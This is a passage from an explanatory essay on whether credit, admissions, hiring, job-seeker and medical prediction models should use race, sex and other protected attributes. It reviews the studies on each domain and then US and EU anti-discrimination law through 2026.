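The audit relied on the platform's estimates of each borrower's race, based on surname and address, and gender, based on first name. The aware model used these estimates, so its race feature also carried information about where people lived. That information, rather than race itself, may explain some of the improvement for Black borrowers. Comparing returns also cannot show whether a lender unfairly refuses people, because it covers only those who got loans.

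Default is a fairly reliable label because the platform knows who repaid. It is less clear why Black borrowers defaulted more often than others with the same recorded finances. Coots and colleagues suggest that groups may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short, though they cannot confirm this. If past discrimination left Black families with less to fall back on, the data have historical bias, and a model that uses race would rate Black borrowers as riskier because of it. Including protected attributes would not help every disadvantaged group, since women stand to gain from a more accurate model while Black borrowers stand to lose. Credit law forbids models that use these attributes.

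Deleting a protected attribute does not necessarily remove information about it from the data. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, found that gender signals remained in a Taiwanese dataset on credit default after they removed the protected attributes and applied standard fairness methods. Proxies can reveal something about a borrower's group but still be too weak to correct the errors caused by omitting the attribute.

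### Predicting who will drop out

Colleges use similar models to find students who need support. Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021), in *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, tested such models on the records of 93,457 campus students and 24,198 online students at a large American public university. They counted students as dropouts if they had not returned a year after first enrolling, which was true of 16.9% of campus students and 40.7% of online students.

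The aware model used 58 features, mostly about students' schooling before college and their first-term courses and grades. Four were protected attributes: gender, under-represented minority status, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. The unaware model left out those four. The researchers trained both models on earlier students and tested them on those who started in autumn 2018.

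Leaving out the protected attributes made no statistically significant difference to performance. Accuracy for online students was 75.8% with the attributes and 75.6% without them, and for students on campus it was 83.9% either way. Both models identified about 67% of the online dropouts and 54% of those on campus. The differences between groups in these measures did not change significantly either. On campus, both models performed worse for some groups than others, especially in the share of dropouts they identified.

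The likely reason is that the attributes predicted very little. The four attributes and their combinations together explained less than 1% of the variation in dropping out. The other features partly revealed gender but not the remaining three attributes, so proxies cannot account for most of the result. In *Testing AI fairness in predicting college dropout rate* (Fleischman, 2021), Kizilcec says that any link between these attributes and dropping out is negligible compared with that of earlier grades.

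Some people object in principle to telling a Black first-year student that they are at risk because earlier Black students dropped out more often. A student who has overcome obstacles to reach college might be more likely to succeed than one with the same grades who faced none. The data slightly support this idea. On campus, adding the attributes moved first-generation students an average of 62 places down the list of 14,275 predicted risks and other students 27 places up.

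Yu and colleagues treat moving first-generation students down the list as a small gain in fairness, because it offsets existing differences in dropout rates. But the list is meant for deciding who gets help. First-generation students on campus did drop out more often (17.9% against 13.5%), and some of them could lose support if they are moved down. As with medical formulas, the effect of looking low-risk depends on how the prediction is used, and the move would benefit these students if the college used the list to turn students away.

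The researchers recommend keeping the attributes, partly because doing so acknowledges that inequality exists. This is a weak reason to put them in a model, since the college can acknowledge inequality just as well by keeping the data for audits. The results don't support either keeping or dropping the attributes. The label was probably accurate enough, and any past discrimination had affected the students' circumstances, which their grades may already have reflected. A college with larger gaps between groups could get a different result.

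### Ranking applicants without race

Race made a much larger difference in a study of admissions. Selective colleges receive far more applications than they can read closely, and some have tried using models to decide which to read first. The University of Texas at Austin used a model called GRADE for graduate applicants until 2020, then dropped it over concerns that it reinforced past biases.

*Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (Lee, Harvey and colleagues, 2024) used 59,833 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university. The researchers trained a model on three years of admissions decisions, then ranked the next year's 15,540 applicants by their predicted chance of admission. The top 20% formed the pool that staff would read first. The researchers then retrained the model with different features removed. In the table, "minority" applicants are those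 from groups that the college application system classes as under-represented, such as Black, Latino and Native American applicants. They made up 16% of all applicants.

| Features removed | Minority share of top pool | Low-income share | First-generation share | Share actually admitted or waitlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 31% | 27% | 47% |
| Race | 20% | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Intended major | 52% | 32% | 29% | 46% |
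| Everything applicants cannot control, including race | 15% | 16% | 11% | 46% |

Removing race cut the minority share of the pool by 62%. Among applicants who submitted test scores, the average rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, roughly the difference between 1480 and 1490 on the SAT. Lee and colleagues conclude that the pool became less diverse without becoming meaningfully stronger academically. But there was little room for a larger rise in scores, since even the students the university admitted averaged only the 98.3rd percentile.

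The label in this study records admissions decisions made while the university could consider race, and minority applicants made up 51% of those admitted. The model's weight on race therefore probably reflects a deliberate effort to admit more minority applicants. The drop from 53% to 20% shows how much that policy affected the ranking, but it is not evidence that a model without race misjudges how well minority students would do at college.

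Removing race also made individual results more arbitrary. To measure this, Lee and colleagues trained each version of the model 1,000 times on random resamples of the same past applications. If M₁ of M models put an applicant in the top pool and M₀ leave them out, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about that applicant is

1 − 2M₀M₁ / (M(M − 1)).

If 900 of 1,000 models put an applicant in the top pool, the applicant scores 0.82. The researchers called a result consistent if it scored at least 0.95, which requires about 97.5% of the models to agree.

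With race in the model, 69% of applicants had consistent results, and 9% of all applicants were consistently in the top pool. Without race, these figures fell to 58% and 5%. The pool holds 20% of applicants, so without race about three-quarters of its places went to people whom a different random sample might have left out. By the researchers' overall measure, arbitrariness rose by 39%, probably because race had clearly separated many applicants under the old policy, and without it more of them were close to the cut-off.

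Arbitrariness increased for Asian, Hispanic, white and multiracial applicants. It fell slightly for Black applicants, but only because the models more consistently left them out of the top pool. Lee and colleagues studied the order in which staff would read applications at one university, not whom it would admit. A college that read every application closely before deciding could see much smaller effects.

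### Hiring from written applications

A résumé can reveal an applicant's group even if the employer doesn't ask for it. Amazon once trained a model to predict job applicants' performance from their résumés. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the company removed names and gender, but the model still discriminated against women because it had learned from a mostly male workforce. Amazon discovered this before using the model on real applicants, but only because it had data on gender. Putting gender back in the model would not have solved the problem, because the bias was in the training data.

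Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which even simple language-processing models could distinguish college essays by the writer's gender and family income. In Isley and colleagues' admissions experiment, removing obvious clues did not hide gender. A language model's answer about a résumé may therefore still depend on gender even if the employer deletes the name first.

A better check is to give the model two versions of the same application that differ only in the clues to the applicant's group, then compare its decisions. When Isley and colleagues ran a version of this test, the model favoured women. An employer cannot tell in advance which group a model will favour, and a result from admissions may not hold for hiring, so employers need to run the comparison on their own vacancies.

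## When does leaving the feature out narrow disparities at little cost?

In the lending and court studies, leaving out sex made predictions worse for women. But leaving out a discriminatory feature can narrow the gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. Höltgen and Oliver offer the main recent defence of this practice, and their explanation starts with the people a model can barely classify.

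### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, half of them women, and approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay. For 100 of the women, the chance of repaying is 52%. A model that approves these 100 women is correct for 52 of them, and a model that refuses them is correct for 48. If the models agree on all other applicants, their accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points, but their approval rates for women differ by 20 points.

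*Model multiplicity* means that many models can be about equally accurate at the same task and still make different decisions. Höltgen and Oliver prove a limit on how different the decisions can be. The cheapest decisions to change are those about people whose chances are closest to 50%. If everyone's chance is at least c away from 50%, a model that gives up ε of the best possible accuracy can disagree with the best model about at most

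ε / (2c)

of all people. If c is 5 percentage points and ε is 1 point, the models can disagree about 10% of people. With two groups of equal size, that is enough to move the selection-rate gap by 20 points.

Calibration does not settle which model to use either. Suppose there are four equally common types of applicant, whose chances of repaying are 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%. A model that distinguishes all four types approves half the applicants. Another model groups the first three types together, correctly gives them an average chance of 45%, and approves only a quarter of applicants. Both models are calibrated, but the first is right 61% of the time and the second 59%.

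As with diabetes screening, the decision-maker has little at stake near the cut-off. A lender is nearly indifferent about whether to approve an applicant with a 52% chance of repaying, though the decision matters more to the applicant.

### What a group term does near the cut-off

Logistic regression, one of the most common ways to predict a yes-or-no outcome, adds up a score z from a person's features and converts it into a probability:

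probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If the model includes sex, it adds the same amount to every man's score, whatever his other features. Suppose this raises one man's probability of success from 0.90 to 0.95, which means his score rises by about 0.75, from 2.20 to 2.94. The same addition raises a man at 0.50 to 0.68, because the curve that converts scores to probabilities is steepest in the middle. The effect is therefore 5 percentage points for a man who was already very likely to succeed, but 18 points for a man at the cut-off of 0.50. Every man whose probability with the addition is between 0.50 and 0.68 is approved, while a woman with the same other features is refused.

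In both cases the model gives the man 2.1 times the woman's odds, which is right if that ratio holds for real men and women at every level. The harm comes when the difference between the groups is smaller near the cut-off than elsewhere, because a single term applies the same ratio at every level.

Höltgen and Oliver found such a misfit in census records from New York. They used education alone, then education and sex, to predict who earned at least $50,000. Near the cut-off, the logistic model that included sex overestimated men's chances and underestimated women's. They also tried *boosted trees*, a method that combines many small decision trees and can fit a different pattern for each sex.

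| Model | Degree men need | Degree women need | Men selected | Women selected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with sex | Associate's | Master's | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees, with sex | Bachelor's | Master's | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Logistic, without sex | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

Switching to boosted trees while keeping sex cut the gap from 26.5 points to 17.7 and slightly improved accuracy, so the rigid group term explains only part of the original gap. Leaving sex out reversed the gap because the women in these records were better educated than the men.

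Whether the reversal is an improvement depends on how the model is used. Women with a bachelor's degree were somewhat less likely to earn $50,000 than the model that left out sex predicted. An employer who used the model to set salaries would be right to ignore that difference if it came from pay discrimination. But a lender who used it to estimate what applicants can repay would overestimate some women's incomes.

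### Tests on census and unemployment records

The main experiments used many more features. Höltgen and Oliver predicted income and employment from American census records, with between 1.4 million and 3.2 million people in each test. They also predicted whether 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland would find work. They trained logistic models and boosted trees with and without the discriminatory feature, which was sex or race in the American data and gender or citizenship in the Swiss data.

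Leaving out the attribute never reduced accuracy by more than 1%, and sometimes increased it. It typically reduced the selection-rate gap by 15% to 80%. The reduction was about 20% for race in the American data. For sex, it reached about 80% when logistic regression predicted income and when boosted trees predicted employment. The datasets are large, so the models probably had enough cases to learn how much the attribute improves prediction.

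The choice of method affected accuracy much more than including or excluding sex did. Boosted trees predicted income correctly for about 82.1% of people, compared with 77.4% for logistic regression. Someone who chooses logistic regression for its simplicity therefore gives up far more accuracy than they would by leaving out sex.

Höltgen and Oliver also try to calculate the effect of removing only the sex term from a logistic model. In the income data, being a woman lowered the score by 0.86. Removing that penalty would select every woman whose predicted chance had been between about 30% and 50%. These women were 6.9% of all the people in the data, so the gap would shrink by about 14.5 points. The researchers' formula does not support their claim that accuracy would change by at most 0.7 points. If the predictions are calibrated, selecting a woman with a 30% chance is wrong 70% of the time,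 compared with 30% for rejecting her. In the worst case, accuracy would therefore fall by 40% of 6.9 points, or about 2.8 points. The experiments are better evidence that the loss of accuracy is small, because they measured the accuracy of retrained models directly.

The calculation also assumes that the group's weight is a penalty. When the weight is a bonus, as it was for minority applicants in the college admissions study, dropping the feature hurts the group.

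### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced in October 2018 that it would use a model to sort unemployed people by their chances of finding work. The research company Synthesis Forschung built the model from records of past cases. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), written by the company's staff, describes how the model worked.

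People went into group A if they had more than a 66% chance of working at least 90 days in the next seven months. They went into group C if they had less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years. Everyone else went into group B. The AMS planned to spend most of its training money on group B. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*, AMS board member Johannes Kopf said this would avoid wasting resources on people who would not benefit.

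The published equation gives a young Austrian man with little schooling, a steady work record and no health problems a score of 0.10, or a 52% chance of finding work. It subtracts 0.14 for being a woman, which lowers the chance to 49%. It subtracts another 0.15 if she cares for children or relatives, which lowers the chance to 45%, but subtracts nothing for a man with the same duties. These penalties were small compared with the 0.70 that the equation subtracts for being 50 or older, but they caused a public outcry.

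Höltgen and Oliver blame the penalties for the larger share of women in group C. But the published equation predicts work over seven months, so it determines who goes into group A. A woman who loses points in that equation may move from A to B, where she would get more help. Holl and colleagues did not publish the two-year equation, which determines who goes into C. The table shows how the model sorted people with complete work records when they first became unemployed. The figures for group B were calculated by subtracting the other two.

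| | Group A (good chances) | Group B (most training) | Group C (poor chances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Women | 21% | 74% | 5% |

Women were therefore more likely than men to be in the group with the most training and also more likely to be in the group with poor chances. Removing gender from the model could have helped women at the lower cut-off but left them with fewer training places at the upper one.

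In his letter *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019) to Austria's equal-treatment ombud, AMS chairman Herbert Buchinger defended the model, writing that its predictions followed people's real chances in the labour market as closely as possible. Care duties counted only for women because the AMS had found no effect on men's chances. After long unemployment, being a woman raised the score, so women were under-represented in group C among everyone then unemployed. Advisers could overrule the model, and people in group C could choose outside counselling at least twice as intensive as usual. Buchinger conceded that poor predicted chances might exclude some people from particular training or job programmes.

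The evidence partly supports him. Among people with complete records whom the model put in group C at the start of their unemployment, its prediction was correct for 84% of the women and 85% of the men. By that measure, the model was not noticeably harsher on women than the records justified.

In *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) object that those records include the effects of employers' discrimination. The AMS was allowed to collect data on how employers hire, but it built the model almost entirely from data about the unemployed. They also warn of a feedback loop in which people in group C get less help, fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model, trained on those outcomes, rates their chances as poor.

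A more basic problem is that even a perfect forecast of a person's chance of finding work would not show how much training would improve that chance, so the AMS could not use the forecast alone to decide where to spend its money. Two women might each have a 20% chance, one because employers undervalue her and the other because she lacks a qualification she could earn in a six-month course. The model would exclude both, although the course might greatly improve the second woman's chances.

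The project ended over data protection. Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, and the AMS went to court. The Supreme Administrative Court issued a decision in the case in December 2023 (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025). Eurofound, an EU agency that studies work, reports that the case then went back for a new review and that the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS on 1 September 2025 because advisers had kept full authority over decisions. By then the AMS had had to delete all the system's data, and VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* describes the project as definitively dead.

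### A Swiss reconstruction

Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they used the Swiss records to estimate what would have happened to group C if the model had ignored gender. They kept the two-year target and the 25% cut-off, and trained each model on ten random splits of the data.

| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, with gender | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 points | 0.680 |
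| Logistic, without gender | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 points | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, with gender | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 points | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, without gender | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 points | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, leaving out gender reduced the gap by almost two-thirds. Among 10,000 people with the same mix of men and women as the Swiss data, about 97 fewer women and 34 more men would have been in group C. Logistic regression's rigid group term cannot explain this result, because boosted trees have no such term and produced the larger gap.

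The nearly equal AUROCs show that both versions rank the whole population about equally well, but they are weak evidence about the small share of people below the cut-off. The researchers also do not report how many people in group C later found work. In the lending audit, too, the AUROCs were nearly equal even though results for Black borrowers differed.

The comparison also leaves out other ways to narrow the gap, such as keeping gender in the model and using a separate cut-off for women. Lipton and colleagues' proof implies that, if the predicted probabilities are right, separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to put 6.1% of women and 4.5% of men in group C. Separate cut-offs would also let the employment service choose the size of the gap, whereas dropping gender leaves whatever gap the other features produce. Dropping gender is simpler, and the service would not need to know anyone's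 gender to make a prediction.

Höltgen and Oliver deliberately left out this comparison because they wanted to show how much basic modelling choices matter. They do not claim that unawareness is enough to make a model fair, and they recommend testing models both with and without the attribute. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) develop ways to sample many equally accurate models and find the fairest. The model without the attribute is only one candidate in such a search, and we have no general reason to expect it to be the fairest.

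### When the attribute makes predictions worse

The case for deletion so far is that it narrows disparities and reduces accuracy only slightly. For some groups, deletion can even make predictions more accurate.

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, give an example with 101 patients. The 25 young men and 25 older women are ill, while the 24 young women and 27 older men are healthy. Without age or sex, the most accurate model predicts that everyone is healthy, which is wrong for 50 people. A model with one weight for being young and another for being female can reduce the errors to 24. But all 24 are young women, whom the simpler model had classified correctly. Both weights raise their predicted risk, and the model cannot represent that patients who are both young and female are healthy.

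The same thing happened on a smaller scale when the researchers predicted sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep, in 1,152 patients.

| Group | Patients | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
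| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding age and sex improved predictions overall but made them worse for young men and older women. The model made one or two extra errors among the young men and about three among the older women, so this table alone is weak evidence.

Suriyakumar and colleagues found that adding group attributes to a standard logistic model significantly increased errors for at least one group in four of six medical datasets. They used a lenient 10% significance level and tested four to six groups in each dataset, so chance could account for some of these results. Training a separate model for each group removed the harm in one dataset, but in another it raised the error rate for HIV-positive patients over 30 by about 10 percentage points.

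They also predicted deaths among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, using sex and race as group attributes. Including these attributes reduced the overall error rate by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" race category. Men in that category would have received more accurate predictions by misreporting their race. For Black women, the model with race was wrong 55.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, and a separate model cut that by roughly 30 points. The test set had only about 400 patients across six groups, so the exact figures are unreliable.

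Manski and colleagues consider a doctor who knows the true risks, and an extra feature can only help such a doctor. A fitted model, by contrast, has a limited form and limited data. Its training usually minimises total error, so it can improve predictions for a large group while worsening them for a small one.

Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race in a medical model only if evidence shows that it improves predictions, but would still collect it to check how the model performs for each group. The check requires training only one more model, without race, and comparing the two models' performance for each group. They warn that this comparison can mislead when the label is a poor measure of what matters, or when people would prefer a particular prediction to an accurate one. For example, an unemployed woman who wants a training place gains nothing from a more accurate forecast that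 puts her in group C.

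## What does the law allow?

Even when using race or sex would make a model fairer, the law may forbid it. American law has two main rules against discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended it.

The second rule comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that either was related to the work, so the Supreme Court ruled against it. European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

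### How a correction can satisfy one rule and break the other

Deleting the attribute normally avoids disparate treatment but can leave a disparate impact in place. Using the attribute to correct that impact can introduce disparate treatment. The lender in the earlier invented example approved 75% of group A and 50% of group B. In hiring, American agencies have long treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. To pass that test, the lender would have to approve 60% of group B (four-fifths of 75%), which it could do by lending to 10 of the group's 50 high-risk applicants. It would still refuse all 25 people in group A with the same predicted risk, and each of them could complain of being refused because of their group.

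The Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that no Black candidate had scored high enough for the vacancies, and threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. Firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Court held that an employer may discard results for this reason only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. But employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

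The legal risk depends on when a builder uses the attribute. It is lowest in testing, where an auditor compares a model's results across groups and nobody's decision changes. In training, the attribute helps set weights that apply to everyone, as in averaging out. The risk is highest in individual decisions, where the result depends on the applicant's own group, so two people who are otherwise alike can get different answers.

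### Credit, hiring, admissions and medicine

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age. A lender therefore cannot use race or sex in a credit score, even if it would make the score more accurate. Age is an exception. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) notes that the act allows age in a statistically sound scoring system, though the score may not count old age against an applicant. Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race and sex so that regulators can monitor the lenders, but other lenders generally may not ask.

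In hiring, Congress banned outright the use of different test cutoffs for different groups. From 1981, the US Employment Service encouraged state offices to report job seekers' aptitude scores as percentiles within their own racial group, a practice called *race-norming*. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with averages of 50 and 40 and a standard deviation of 10. A score of 50 would be at the 50th percentile in the first group and the 84th in the second. Offices that referred people to employers by percentile therefore selected similar shares of each group.

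A committee of the National Academy of Sciences defended score adjustments in 1989 because a larger share of capable Black workers than of capable white workers missed out on referrals. The test generally did not underestimate Black workers' performance, but it caused this gap because it predicted performance only moderately well. The invented lender's model had the same fault, despite its perfect calibration.

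Congress disagreed with the committee. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban makes no exception for adjustments that improve accuracy, and it probably covers models that score job applicants. Courts have been more flexible about physical tests. In 2016, a federal appeals court accepted in principle that the FBI could require 30 push-ups from male trainees and 14 from female trainees if the standards were equally demanding.

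In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against two universities that gave some applicants an advantage because of their race. It reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a college may give credit for the courage or determination they describe. But a college could no longer rank applicants with a model that uses race, like the one in the admissions study described earlier. According to HR Dive (2026), workplace experts expected the ruling to make employers more cautious too, although it applied only to higher education.

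The rules are looser in medicine. A 2024 federal regulation forbids healthcare providers that receive federal money from discriminating through *patient care decision support tools*, which range from printed formulas to AI. From May 2025, it also required providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. It did not ban those inputs, so a hospital could try to justify a cancer model that included race. Providers did not have to look for tools that used none of these inputs, even though the health-cost score harmed Black patients without using race.

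### Is race-aware design a form of discrimination?

These rules do not make clear how a builder may use race when designing a model that will not use it to make predictions. Legal scholars such as Jason Bent, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang treat race-aware models as differential treatment and try to defend them under the Supreme Court's affirmative action doctrine, which demands a strong justification. Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that a use of race needs such a justification only if it is discrimination, and that these scholars have not first established that it is.

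American law has never required people to ignore race completely. Employers collect demographic data, police include race in descriptions of suspects, and courts have let employers recruit more widely to diversify their applicant pool. Under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a plaintiff has to show that an employer took action against them because of their race. Under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds governments, the plaintiff has to show that the government classified people by race. Kim argues that many ways of fixing a model involve neither action against someone because of their race nor classification by race.

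Kim's other main argument rests on model multiplicity. Designers choose the data, the label and the method, so no model is the single correct one. A white applicant rejected by a revised model cannot claim a right to the result an earlier draft would have given. The firefighters in New Haven had a stronger claim because they had already taken the exam.

The argument is strongest for repairs that an employer would want regardless of their racial effect, such as replacing prejudiced ratings with better ones. It is weaker when a builder trains two equally accurate models and picks one because it approves more Black applicants, because the builder is then choosing based on race. Kim accepts that some methods are probably illegal and that the law on others is uncertain.

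Courts have sometimes allowed similar choices. A selective public high school in Virginia dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for top students from each middle school, partly to admit a more diverse class. Staff did not know applicants' race when they chose whom to admit. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year.

Kim also finds it odd to describe removing bias against Black defendants as discrimination against white ones, because criminal courts hand out punishments rather than opportunities. This argument is persuasive if a court simply detains fewer people. But in Yang and Dobbie's simulations, a fixed share of defendants went free, so a model that released more Black defendants had to release fewer white ones.

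The CFPB now takes a view much closer to the one Kim opposes. It argues that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims have to study outcomes by race and change their policies in response, which can amount to the racial balancing that the Constitution forbids. It quotes Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, in which he complained of "a racial thumb on the scales". Critics reply that the Harvard case did not concern disparate impact, and that lending to one person need not deprive anyone else. Scalia's opinion also did not bind other courts, and the majority in *Ricci* expressly left room for fair design.

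### The search for a less discriminatory model

A disparate-impact claim over hiring has three stages. The worker shows that a practice disadvantages a group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt. The credit rules used to contain a similar test. A lender needed a legitimate business reason for a practice, one it could not achieve reasonably well by means with a less disparate impact.

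Model multiplicity makes the last stage more important, because another model may be almost as accurate but have a much smaller gap. A lender that had never looked for one would find it hard to defend its own model as necessary. No general federal statute requires companies to search for alternatives, but a company that doesn't search risks a plaintiff finding one, though few plaintiffs have the data to do so.

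In a search, the builder trains many models without race or sex, compares their accuracy and their selection rates for each group, and chooses one. The attribute is used only in testing. The comparison should be made on cases the models were not trained on, because among hundreds of models some will have a small gap between groups by luck. The law does not specify how much accuracy a company must give up, so the company should set its limit and write down its reasons before it sees the results.

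### The American retreat in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) reports that in December the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. A month later, the federal housing department proposed deleting its own disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to the courts (HUD, 2026).

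The CFPB then changed the credit rules. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal as written. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. The CFPB reasons that the Supreme Court has found disparate-impact liability in statutes that refer to an action's effects, with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", and that the credit act contains no such phrase. Opponents reply that the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes, wording the Court had used in *Griggs*, and that a Senate report on the 1976 law named *Griggs* as a guide.

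Opponents of the rule have sued. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend it during the case, and that written arguments are scheduled into December 2026.

Lenders are still liable if they use a neutral feature as a proxy with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by a protected attribute. Because the rule covers "advantaging", a lender could break it while trying to correct a model, for example by training the model to favour features typical of women in order to approve more of them. Under CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may also no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who can join a special credit programme. Such programmes had been a lawful way to lend to people whom ordinary standards excluded.

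The agencies cannot abolish disparate-impact claims on their own. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows them. Some state laws also allow them. Congress wrote them into Title VII, which covers employment, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the Justice Department unit that advises the executive branch, concluded in June that the Title VII provisions are unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) interprets and applies them. That opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

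The EEOC has also withdrawn its 1979 guidelines on when employers could use race or sex to address past discrimination. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. The agency also planned to withdraw its guidelines on selection tests, which are the source of the four-fifths rule. Ogletree Deakins (2026) reported that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026. Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring for disparate impact, since they could still be liable for it after the guidelines were withdrawn.

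American builders therefore face more federal suspicion when they use race to correct a model, but private plaintiffs and states can still sue them over unequal results. Comparing a model's results across groups is still the most useful protection against both kinds of claim, as long as builders don't respond by treating individual applicants differently based on their group.

### Sex and ethnicity in European law

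The leading European case on individual decisions concerned insurance. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women the same but let member states make exceptions where reliable statistics showed that sex affected risk. The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats challenged these exceptions, and in 2011 the Court of Justice ruled them invalid from December 2012 because they had no time limit and so defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment.

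Guidelines from the European Commission let insurers keep customers' sex in their records and use it in aggregate, for example to estimate total claims, as long as it did not affect what an individual paid. The guidelines also allowed features that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine, if those features affected risk in their own right. Averaging out appears to fit these rules well, because the insurer uses sex to estimate the separate effect of engine size and then charges both sexes the same.

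A company may have no right even to hold data on ethnicity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids companies to process *special categories* of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or substantial public interest with a basis in law. Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data-protection rules apply to them. A company cannot avoid the ban by guessing someone's ethnicity, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that the ban also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly.

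Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception that let providers, the companies that develop AI systems, process special categories of data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced this exception with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the Omnibus entered into force.

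Under European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the permission now also covers organisations that use AI systems built by others, and systems that are not high-risk. It applies only when the processing is strictly necessary, a test that European data-protection authorities had urged lawmakers to keep, according to National Law Review (2026). A company also has to meet six conditions:

- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
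- The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why no others would do.

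These conditions suit some corrections better than others. A company could use ethnicity to reweight its training cases and then delete it. Separate cut-offs for each ethnic group fit the conditions badly, because the company would need every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it used the system. Deleting the data also makes it harder to check later whether the bias has come back. The ban on sharing seems to prevent a company from simply sending the data to an outside auditor.

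The permission is already in force, but the duties it supports take effect later. The requirement to examine training data for bias applies to high-risk systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from December 2027, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2028. Other companies may use the permission, but it does not require them to look for bias. A separate Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR, but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that it was still going through the legislative process.

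### Auditing without the attribute

A company that is allowed to hold the attribute but not use it in decisions can keep it separate from the model. A compliance team stores the data, tests the candidate models that the builders submit, and reports back only each group's error and selection rates. Employers and American mortgage lenders can do this with data they already collect. The credit rules give other American lenders a narrow option, letting them ask for race or sex for certain self-tests. Congress encouraged these tests in 1996 by legally protecting the results if lenders fix the problems they find.

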